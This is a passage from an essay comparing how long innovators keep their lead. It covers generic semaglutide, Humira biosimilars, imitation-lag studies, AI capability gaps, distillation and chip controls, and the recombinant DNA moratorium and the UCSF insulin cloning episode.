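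Indian companies could launch so quickly because some already had approval. Sun Pharma got it in December 2025 and Natco in February 2026, according to Business Today's *India's weight loss drug moment* (2026). Generics cost between 1,300 and 4,500 rupees a month, compared with 10,850 to 16,400 for Wegovy. Novo Nordisk had cut Wegovy's price by up to 37 percent four months earlier. Eris was the cheapest of the companies compared in *Generic Semaglutide hits India* (Sharma, 2026), at 220 rupees a shot from a multi-dose vial, while Dr Reddy's charged 4,200 rupees a month.

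By September, generics made up 74 percent of semaglutide units sold in India, and 84 percent of injections. Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026) reports that total sales rose from 114,000 units in February, when generics were still illegal, to about 434,000 in September. At a 74 percent generic share, the original products still sold about 113,000 units in September, almost the same as in February. Generics therefore took most of the market in their first six months mainly by reaching new patients. Lower prices probably still reduced Novo Nordisk's revenue.

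Novo Nordisk had also lost much of its Indian lead before any generic arrived. Financial Express' *Weight-loss drug prices down 70-90% as generics hit the shelves* (2026) reports that Mounjaro, a newer Eli Lilly drug with a different molecule, already had nearly 85 percent of the Indian market for drugs of this type. Mounjaro's patent lasts until 2036.

Novo Nordisk lost the Canadian patent on its GLP-1 drug years early because it did not pay a fee. The unpaid bill was $450 including the late charge, according to Pharmapractice's *Novo Nordisk теряет канадский рынок из-за неоплаченной пошлины в $450*, and Canadian law did not let the company restore the patent. A separate eight-year ban on generics that rely on the original company's data kept copies out until January 2026. Generic companies then had to wait for the regulator's approval. Nine had applied by late 2025, but BioSpace's *Generic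 of Novo’s GLP-1 arrives in Canada* reports that Dr Reddy's and Sandoz, the early front-runners, were slow to supply extra information.

Apotex followed Dr Reddy's into Canadian pharmacies in May 2026. Ireland (2026), in *Generic semaglutide to hit Canadian pharmacies this week*, reports that Apotex priced its version at about a third of Ozempic's price. That was well below what the national pricing agreement required. According to CityNews' *Health Canada approves 2nd generic version of Ozempic* (2026), the first generic may cost 75 to 85 percent of the brand's price, and the price falls to 50 percent when there are two generics and about 35 percent when there are three or more.

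In the United States, the patent has kept ordinary generics off the market, and Novo Nordisk has settled with several companies that wanted to sell them. But the law makes an exception during shortages, when the FDA lets compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines themselves, produce their own versions. These pharmacies were supposed to stop in May 2025, after the shortage ended. Months later, Novo Nordisk complained that large-scale copying was continuing, according to finanzen.net's *Novo Nordisk-Aktie schwach* (2025). The company has an interest in making that complaint, but it suggests that a temporary exception can be hard to end once suppliers and customers depend on it.

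Novo Nordisk's losses were still small compared with its total sales, and its largest market remained protected. In February 2026 the company forecast that the expiries would cut group sales that year by a low single-digit percentage, with the largest part of the loss in Canada, according to Global News' *Novo Nordisk says generic Ozempic, Wegovy will slow sales in Canada* (2026).

### What the patent does not teach

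Dr Reddy's was among the first companies to sell generic semaglutide in both India and Canada, but in July 2026 it found an impurity in the active ingredient while scaling up production and stopped commercial supplies. Mint's *Dr Reddy's delays semaglutide supplies due to API issue* reports that the company cut its forecast for the financial year from 12 million injection pens to between 6 and 7 million. Torrent, which sold Dr Reddy's injections under its own brand, recalled some batches. Supplies resumed on November 30, according to Reuters' *India's Dr Reddy's resumes commercial supplies of semaglutide* (2026).

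Semaglutide is a chain of 31 amino acids with a fatty part attached, which makes the drug last for a week in the body. It is a much larger molecule than those in ordinary pills. Harshad Lalwani, who runs an Indian biotechnology company, says in Outlook Business' *One Goal, 50 Brands* (2026) that few Indian companies can make such a molecule consistently on a large scale. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down, so a competitor that knows exactly what to make may still have to learn how to make it.

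This problem is greater for biologic drugs, which are usually large proteins made by living cells. Small changes in the cells, or in how a factory grows them and purifies the protein, can change the final product. A patent may disclose the protein's structure and one way of producing it, but the original company can keep its commercial cell line and much of its factory know-how secret. A competitor has to develop its own cells, buy samples of the original drug, and adjust its process until the two products match closely enough.

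A copy of a biologic drug is called a biosimilar, an approved near-copy, because nobody can show that two biologics are identical in the way that two simple chemicals are. Regulators therefore ask for more evidence than for a generic. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission estimated that a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million to develop. Fewer companies can afford this, and fewer competitors usually means smaller price cuts. Many American pharmacists also cannot substitute a biosimilar as freely as a generic.

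American Action Forum's *The Patent Cliff and the Drug Market's Innovation Cycle* cites an estimate that generics and biosimilars saved the American health system $467 billion in 2024, only $20.2 billion of it from biosimilars. Biosimilars saved less partly because they are newer. The first went on sale in the United States in 2015, while generics have had a simple route to approval since 1984.

### Humira's two launch dates

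The arthritis drug Humira, a biologic made by AbbVie, shows how much of a biosimilar's delay can come from the law. The FDA approved Amgen's version in September 2016, shortly before Humira's main American patent expired. Amgen launched it in Europe in October 2018 but not in the United States until January 2023, because AbbVie had obtained more than 100 other American patents on Humira and Amgen had agreed to wait as part of a settlement.

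Amgen launched the drug in the United States four years and three months after launching it in Europe. Manufacturing cannot explain the delay, because Amgen was already selling the drug there. The FDA had approved it more than six years before the US launch.

The technical delay is harder to measure. Humira first reached American patients in early 2003, and the Indian company Zydus launched a near-copy, or biosimilar, in India in December 2014, so a competitor needed 12 years at most. The true figure is probably lower, since companies planning to sell in Europe or America had little reason to finish long before the patents there expired. Humira is good evidence that biosimilars take years to develop, but the law, rather than technical difficulty, set the American launch date.

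AbbVie discounted Humira by up to 80 percent in some European tenders, where one buyer chooses a supplier for a whole hospital system or country. In the United States, however, biosimilars had only about 2 percent of the market at the end of 2023. The companies that manage drug benefits for insurers received large rebates on Humira, so many kept it on their lists of covered drugs. Biosimilars' market share rose quickly after CVS Caremark, one of the largest of these companies, dropped Humira from its main lists in April 2024. A lead can therefore outlast both the patent and the technical difficulty of copying the product if the leader has the right contracts with buyers.

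### Moving to the next drug

AbbVie used its extra years of protection in the United States to build up Skyrizi and Rinvoq, two newer drugs for many of the diseases Humira treats. Humira's worldwide sales fell from $21.2 billion in 2022 to $9.0 billion in 2024. That year the two newer drugs brought in $17.7 billion together.

Companies usually try to have a successor ready before a drug's protection ends, because defending the old drug against ten generics at a few percent of its former price is rarely worthwhile. Novo Nordisk, for example, has a pill version of Wegovy, which it expects to offset some of the sales lost to generic injections. In an opinion piece, *Big pharma's patent cliff meets a new biotech Cold War*, Garthwaite (2026), a professor of strategy, estimates that drugs with $350 billion in annual sales will lose patent protection by 2030. He expects this to push companies to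 find new drugs, including by licensing them from Chinese laboratories. Evidence from the United States supports the general point, since American companies about to lose exclusivity started more research projects after *FTC v. Actavis*. But a successor can fail in trials or arrive late, and a company cannot speed it up just because a patent is about to expire.

Bristol-Myers reacted differently to the early Plavix generic in 2006. It increased its advertising to patients, and an executive said the company would stay focused on Plavix "full steam", according to MM&M's *BMS ups DTC to fend off generic Plavix*. Apotex's sales had been stopped and more than five years of protection remained, so the company could expect to win back its customers. When the American patent protection ended in 2012, it could no longer expect that, and Plavix sales almost disappeared.

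## How fast do rivals catch up where no patent stops them?

Most products can go on sale without a regulator's approval, so innovators outside the drug industry need other ways to delay copies. Their lead lasts as long as the imitation lag, the time between an innovation's first appearance and a rival's working equivalent. Secrecy, skill and speed can lengthen it. Economists have studied these leads in American manufacturing since the early 1980s, and their results give a baseline for AI.

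### What it takes to copy a product

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Competitors had copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated how much a copy would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost on average about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. The costs include research, building the factory and starting to market the product.

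Individual products varied widely. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken. For about one in seven, the copy cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent disclosed. Competitors imitated even patented innovations quickly, copying 60 percent of the successful ones within four years.

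Mansfield's 70 percent figure is based on imitation time measured from the start of the imitator's research, so a rival's total lag also depends on when it starts. In a 1985 study of 100 American companies, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

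Suppose an innovator does a year of research, decides to develop the product, and launches it four years after that. A copy takes three and a half years at Mansfield's average ratio. A rival that hears of the decision 15 months after it is made and starts immediately will launch nine months after the innovator. A rival that waits for the launch will be three and a half years behind. This assumes that the early starter can work just as fast without a finished product to take apart, which is doubtful. Still, the example shows how much of a lead can depend on when rivals start.

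The 1981 study probably makes copying look easier than it was. Its averages leave out failed attempts to copy, since these have no imitation time. The four-year figure also leaves out innovations that failed commercially, which rivals had little reason to copy. Of the 48 products in the study, 35 were chemicals or drugs.

In a larger survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives how many months or years a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. The table shows how many of 129 lines of business had each median answer.

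| Time to duplicate | Major new product, no patent | Major new product, patented | Typical new product, no patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 22 | 6 | 67 |
| 1 to 3 years | 89 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 12 | 40 | 4 |
| More than 5 years | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Timely duplication not possible | 2 | 9 | 0 |

A major product without a patent therefore usually took one to three years to duplicate, and a typical one less than a year. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, and executives in the same industry often disagreed. The survey covered only companies with publicly traded securities, so it largely missed start-ups.

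Leads also became shorter during the twentieth century. In a 2001 paper, Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 major products introduced between 1887 and 1986. At the start of the twentieth century, competitors took almost 33 years on average to enter the market after a product's launch. For products launched between 1967 and 1986, they took 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change mainly to larger markets and to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between companies. However, they measured when competitors entered the market, not when their products matched the leader's. Their sample also consists of products that became important, so it provides little evidence about those that failed.

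### Why drug companies rely on patents and most others do not

In a survey by Levin and colleagues, 650 respondents in 130 lines of business rated ways of protecting a new product from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Patents averaged 4.3, well below lead time (5.4) and sales and service (5.6). Drug executives gave product patents 6.5, while computer executives gave them 3.4. Among the 18 industries with at least ten respondents, drugs was the only one in which a majority rated product patents above every alternative.

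Levin and colleagues think patents work well for drugs because it is easy to show that two pills contain the same molecule. It is much harder to show that a part in one complicated machine does the same work, in much the same way, as a patented part in another. Across all industries, executives said the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them.

*Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), emphasizes clinical trials instead. According to industry-sponsored studies, trials make up about 70 percent of the cost of developing a drug, and generic companies do not have to repeat them. INET argues that molecules themselves are probably not much easier to copy than products in many other industries. Both explanations can be right, since INET's is about why drug companies need so much protection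 and the other is about why patents stop copies of drugs.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in 1994 and asked what percentage of their innovations each method of protection had protected effectively. The laboratories reported that lead time had protected 53 percent of product innovations, secrecy 51 percent and patents 35 percent. Semiconductor laboratories reported 60 percent for secrecy and 27 percent for patents.

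Even drug laboratories put secrecy (54 percent) slightly ahead of patents (50 percent), which seems to contradict the earlier survey. This is partly because the 1994 survey included smaller companies. When Cohen and colleagues dropped companies with annual sales below $500 million, patents came first in drugs and several other industries. The percentages also count every innovation equally, so a drug company that protects one best-selling product with a patent and nine minor ones with secrecy would report a low figure for patents.

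### How far behind are AI's followers?

Researchers usually estimate leads in AI from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. It measures a lag as the time between the leader first reaching a given score and a follower reaching it.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. A few months later, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two averages probably differ in part because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in that period. ChinaTalk later estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China,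 puts the American lead at "at least several months" and acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain.

These lags are much shorter than the one to three years that executives in the 1980s estimated rivals would need to copy most major unpatented products. But benchmarks can understate a lead. Every test has a maximum score, so a follower can match the leader's score while the leader keeps improving at work the test does not cover. A follower can also train for well-known benchmarks and then do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Outsiders may also be unable to test the leader's best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, so a comparison of publicly available models would have missed it.

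Benchmarks can overstate a lead too. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If so, their open-weight models no longer show how advanced they are. An average score can also hide skills in which the follower has already caught up.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose a follower releases a model in July that matches what the leader could do in January, and releases nothing more until December. The lag is six months in July and nearly 11 months just before the December release, even if the follower's researchers made steady progress throughout.

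### How followers learn

The executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought companies learned most about rivals' new products by doing their own research, which they rated 5.0 out of 7. Taking the product apart got 4.8, licensing got 4.6, and hiring a rival's researchers and reading publications each got 4.1. AI companies learn about rivals' products in similar ways.

Published science spreads faster than technology. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used citations to measure the lag between companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear some time after people have read and used an idea, so these figures probably overstate how long knowledge takes to spread.

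AI companies can respond much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the details of the training secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and an account of how it was trained. A follower that knows an approach works can skip much of the search for it, even without the leader's details.

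Researchers who change jobs take know-how with them, including things nobody has written down. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading American AI companies have research staff there. In 2025, for example, Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI.

Followers also benefit because AI becomes cheaper to train. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. The plausible range was five to 14 months. Suppose a leader has R times as much computing power for training as a follower, and both can use the same methods. The follower can then match the leader's current model after about

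8 × log₂(R) months.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power takes about 27 months to reach the leader's current level, or about 13 if the follower's computing power also doubles every eight months. This is a rough illustration, but it shows that a follower can reach that level without ever having as many chips as the leader. The follower has to wait longer if it can't learn the leader's methods.

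Stealing a model's parameters, or weights, would reduce the imitation lag for that model to almost nothing. The thief would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one, so thieves may want other secrets too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

### The dispute over distillation

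Followers can also distil a rival's model by training their own model on its answers, or use it to grade their own model's answers. DeepSeek showed in 2025 how effective distillation can be by using about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own models, to make much smaller models better at reasoning. But a follower needs a capable model to start from and, according to Anthropic, a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively.

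American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models.

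Anthropic calls this industrial espionage. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the labs depend on.

DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the charge before Anthropic made its accusations, so the denial does not answer them. While its R1 paper was under review at *Nature* in 2025, the company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some text written by AI.

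Supporters of open models worry that a crackdown on distillation would also catch legitimate work. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies, defends distillation as a common way to improve and test models. It acknowledges that unlawful extraction from closed models is a valid concern, but calls for narrow legal and commercial remedies. OpenAI and Google, which had both condemned distillation attacks, signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

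Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should be legal. Anthropic has asked for legislation clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

The public evidence that developers distil rivals' models is better than the evidence on how much they gain from it. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a model improved. A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text written by both. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that drafting of all kinds saves Chinese laboratories about seven months, so if the estimates are right, distillation alone saves them less.

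### How long does a frontier model earn its keep?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House AI adviser, says that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every week of delay is therefore expensive, he argues. Ball was criticizing government limits on which companies could use the newest models.

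If rivals will match a model six months from now whatever its developer does, delaying its release by a month removes a sixth of its time in the lead. For a drug with 14 years of exclusivity, a month is less than 1 percent of that period. A delay shortens the lead less when rivals copy the model, because they have to wait for the release too. Ball's argument is therefore strongest for competition between leading laboratories that make most of their progress through their own research.

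Ball gives no figures in the passage. A model may also keep earning money after rivals match it. Executives in the Levin survey rated sales and service slightly above lead time as protection for new products. Contracts similarly protected Humira after biosimilars arrived. A company that has built its software around one AI model may also be slow to switch suppliers.

### Holding followers back with chip controls

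Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that access to these products was the most important of the factors under American control that could let China close the gap. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrict.

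Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and Chinese companies cannot legally buy them. Without these machines, Chinese factories struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers. But AI development also needs electricity, which chip controls do not affect. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

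Estimates of the American advantage in chips vary widely. Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and were probably made in about 100 times the quantity, which implies an advantage of about 400 to one. Five months later, Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, an advantage of 25 to one. It also cited an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.

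The last estimate is the most relevant to the size of the lead, because Chinese developers use foreign chips as well as Chinese ones. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Developers can also legally rent chips abroad, because American law controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres.

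The controls have made computing power scarcer in China, and executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage one of their main constraints. Their effect on the American lead is less clear. Chinese models were still only months behind after almost four years of controls, and nobody knows how close they would have been without them. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap to smuggling, offshore data centres, distillation and Chinese talent. That explanation may be correct, but it makes the claim of success hard to test, because a small gap can be blamed on loopholes instead of counting against the controls.

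Anthropic thinks closing these loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The earlier formula gives a similar range for a follower with an 11-fold disadvantage in computing power: a lag of about 14 months if its computing power doubles every eight months, and about 28 months if it does not grow. The current gap is much smaller, which suggests that Chinese developers gain a lot from copying or that the best of them have more computing power for training than national totals imply.

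Some critics argue that chip shortages encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips and find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the export controls, and that researchers need computing power to discover better methods, so a shortage slows that work too. Both points could be true and the controls could still have made Chinese companies try harder.

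American policy has also been inconsistent, which makes its effects harder to measure. On December 2, 2025, Chhabra urged the government not to allow exports of chips like Nvidia's H200. Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

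## What did the recombinant DNA moratorium stop, and who gained ground?

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it every time the cell divides, and may also make the protein that an inserted gene encodes.

In the early 1970s biologists saw that recombinant DNA techniques could make bacteria produce medicines, and some feared that they could also create dangerous new microbes. This time the leading researchers held back their own work instead of their rivals', first in one laboratory and then across the field.

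### Berg's group stops and others carry on

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The plasmid would act as a vector, carrying the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

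Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter after consulting a colleague. Mertz had already decided against the experiment. She thought society, not scientists alone, should decide whether it wanted genetic engineering.

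The group stopped only the last step, putting the joined DNA into living cells. In October 1971 David Jackson, also in Berg's laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found a much easier way to join DNA. The enzyme *Eco*RI, which Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) supplied, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with it. By early June Mertz had used this method to make plasmids that could, in theory, copy themselves in bacteria. When somebody at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried this, she replied that she had destroyed the plasmids in a steriliser because of the possible hazard.

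Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg at Stanford, discussed the Mertz and Davis method at a conference in Hawaii in November 1972 and agreed to collaborate. By March 1973 they had put recombinant plasmids into *E. coli* and shown that the bacteria copied them. The plasmids made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, so this work also carried risks.

John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had watched Mertz give up her project. He chose frog DNA because it was much less likely to raise safety concerns. By October 1973 he, Cohen and Boyer had shown that *E. coli* could copy it and transcribe it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. This was the first time anyone had cloned an animal gene, meaning that each colony of bacteria contained identical copies of one piece of the original DNA. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded, and was upset.

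Yi argues that the suspension gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity, and the dates support this. Mertz had plasmids ready about nine months before Cohen and Boyer's first success, although nobody knows whether hers would have worked. Berg's group lost this lead quickly because it had published its methods. Its rivals needed only to complete the final step, and one of the group's students helped them.

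Berg's laboratory could have kept its lead even after it dropped SV40 as a precaution. Morrow showed that a researcher could clone an animal gene without using tumour viruses. Berg's laboratory could have done the same experiment under its own name if it had looked for a safer substitute when it dropped the virus.

Berg's group lost the credit for the first cloning, and Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique. Licences on their patents eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, so his laboratory might not have obtained a patent even if it had come first. His scientific reputation did not suffer, and he shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on recombinant DNA. Cohen and Boyer never received one for theirs.

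### The Berg letter

Boyer described the plasmid experiment at a conference in June 1973, and some of the younger scientists there were alarmed. The conference's chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's own journal. As Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, explain, the signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better:

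- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins;
- inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into plasmids, or into viruses that infect bacteria.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked only that experiments joining other animal DNA to plasmids be "carefully weighed", so laboratories could continue work like Morrow's. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting.

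Some European biologists suspected that the Americans were protecting their lead. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague saying that the Americans were creating a "closed shop". The colleague thought the Americans had obtained interesting first results and would probably continue while their moratorium kept others from taking up the technique.

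This suspicion had some basis. Cohen's laboratory had already moved a resistance gene from another species into *E. coli*, the kind of experiment he and the other signatories now wanted to defer. But the letter applied to Americans too, and there is little sign that it shut Europeans out. European biologists helped write the later rules and pressed for the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that neither side would have an advantage. Weissmann himself announced in January 1980 that his laboratory had cloned a human interferon gene, then one of the most sought-after goals in the field.

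### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They voted to replace the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Most work could resume under containment, the physical and biological barriers that keep organisms from escaping the laboratory or surviving outside it. Some of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

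NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. The final guidelines, released in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory needed little beyond ordinary good practice. Researchers who cloned rat genes worked under much stricter conditions, with contained air, a change of clothes and close control of waste. Work with natural human genes generally required P4, the equivalent of a military laboratory for germ warfare research, and few such laboratories existed.

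The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using approved combinations of vectors and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. The advisory committee reviewed each new vector, and nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it.

Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory set off a public fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which is also home to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mayor Alfred Vellucci and other opponents objected that scientists were deciding for themselves how much risk to impose on the city. In July 1976 the city council suspended P3 and P4 experiments and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. The board recommended letting the work continue with some extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council replaced the ban with an ordinance. Several other local governments also passed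 restrictions.

### What stopped, and for how long

| Period | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1971 to July 1974 | Berg's group did not put SV40 DNA into bacteria | Berg's group joined DNA in test tubes, while Cohen, Boyer and Morrow cloned bacterial and frog DNA |
| July 1974 to February 1975 | Researchers deferred experiments with new resistance genes, toxin genes and animal viruses | Other cloning, DNA sequencing, gene synthesis and Stanford's patent application |
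| February 1975 to June 1976 | The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits, and others waited for suitable laboratories and bacteria | Lower-risk cloning under interim rules |
| July 1976 to February 1977 | Cambridge suspended P3 and P4 experiments | Lower-risk work in Cambridge and permitted work elsewhere |
| June 1976 to about 1979 | Researchers could not clone most natural human genes outside P4 laboratories | Cloning of rat genes and of synthetic genes |

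The moratorium, strictly defined, lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which is broader than what Berg and his colleagues asked for, but nearly two years did pass between their letter and the final guidelines.

Related techniques improved considerably in the meantime. Teams at Harvard and at Cambridge in England found ways to sequence DNA about ten times faster. At MIT, Har Gobind Khorana's group built a working gene from chemicals, which took 24 researchers nine years. When the NIH issued its guidelines, biologists could combine these methods with gene splicing, and research moved very fast. This was an overhang, although laboratories would probably have developed the same methods without a pause.

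The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Researchers had shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature. They had also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they were less likely to use natural animal genes by accident.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate, without a calculation, in his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975. Walters defends the process, but thinks the worst problem between 1976 and 1978 was the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists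 to call for caution, complained that the rules were changing too slowly. Fredrickson adds that the early restrictions made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were.

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg for experiments that the early rules treated as dangerous. Governments then relaxed the rules, and the facility soon became obsolete.

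### The race for the rat insulin gene

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Bacteria that made human insulin would be valuable, and the insulin gene was small enough to study with the new methods. Three groups led the work: William Rutter's and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF, Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard, and Genentech, a company that Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976.

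The two university groups began with rats. They extracted messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that cells use to make a protein, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA, called complementary DNA or cDNA. They then had to insert the cDNA into a vector and find the few bacteria that had taken up the insulin gene.

Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, wanted to use pBR322, a new vector from Boyer's laboratory that worked better than the certified ones. Between January 15 and 17, 1977, the NIH advisory committee approved it provisionally but asked for more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there phoned Ullrich. Ullrich apparently took the approval to mean he could use the vector, and he began cloning almost immediately.

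*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, reconstructs what followed. On February 4 Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones but kept examining those they had, and in early March they confirmed that one contained the rat insulin gene. On March 19, after Rutter had spoken informally to a senior NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The NIH certified a different vector, pMB9, on April 18. On May 9 the group submitted a paper that described cloning the gene with pMB9, and two weeks later it announced its success at a press conference.

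Nobody at the press conference mentioned the earlier experiment. The head of the NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of it in September, when a reporter from *Science* phoned him. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

A federal judge took a harsher view in 1995, when the university was suing the drug company Eli Lilly for infringing its insulin patent. He found that the researchers had kept DNA from the forbidden clones and used the resulting data in their paper and patent application. He also found that commercial interests had driven them to continue, although Rutter had told a Senate committee otherwise. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech in March 1977 read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge ruled the patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997 because it considered the choice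 of vector irrelevant to whether the invention deserved a patent, but Lilly won the case on other grounds.

UCSF probably gained little time over Harvard by breaking the rules. Ullrich's first attempt took 46 days, from January 16 to March 3. If he had waited until April 18 to start and taken just as long, he would have had the gene on June 3, less than four weeks after the UCSF group submitted its paper. Gilbert's group at Harvard did not get bacteria to make rat insulin until 1978. The judge still thought it was impossible to know whether UCSF would have applied for a patent first if it had followed the rules.

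Tests in May 1977 indicated that the vector UCSF had used, pBR322, was among the safest available when used in weakened bacteria, and the NIH certified it in July. UCSF had therefore used a safer vector than the one it was later allowed to use.

### Human insulin and the synthetic gene

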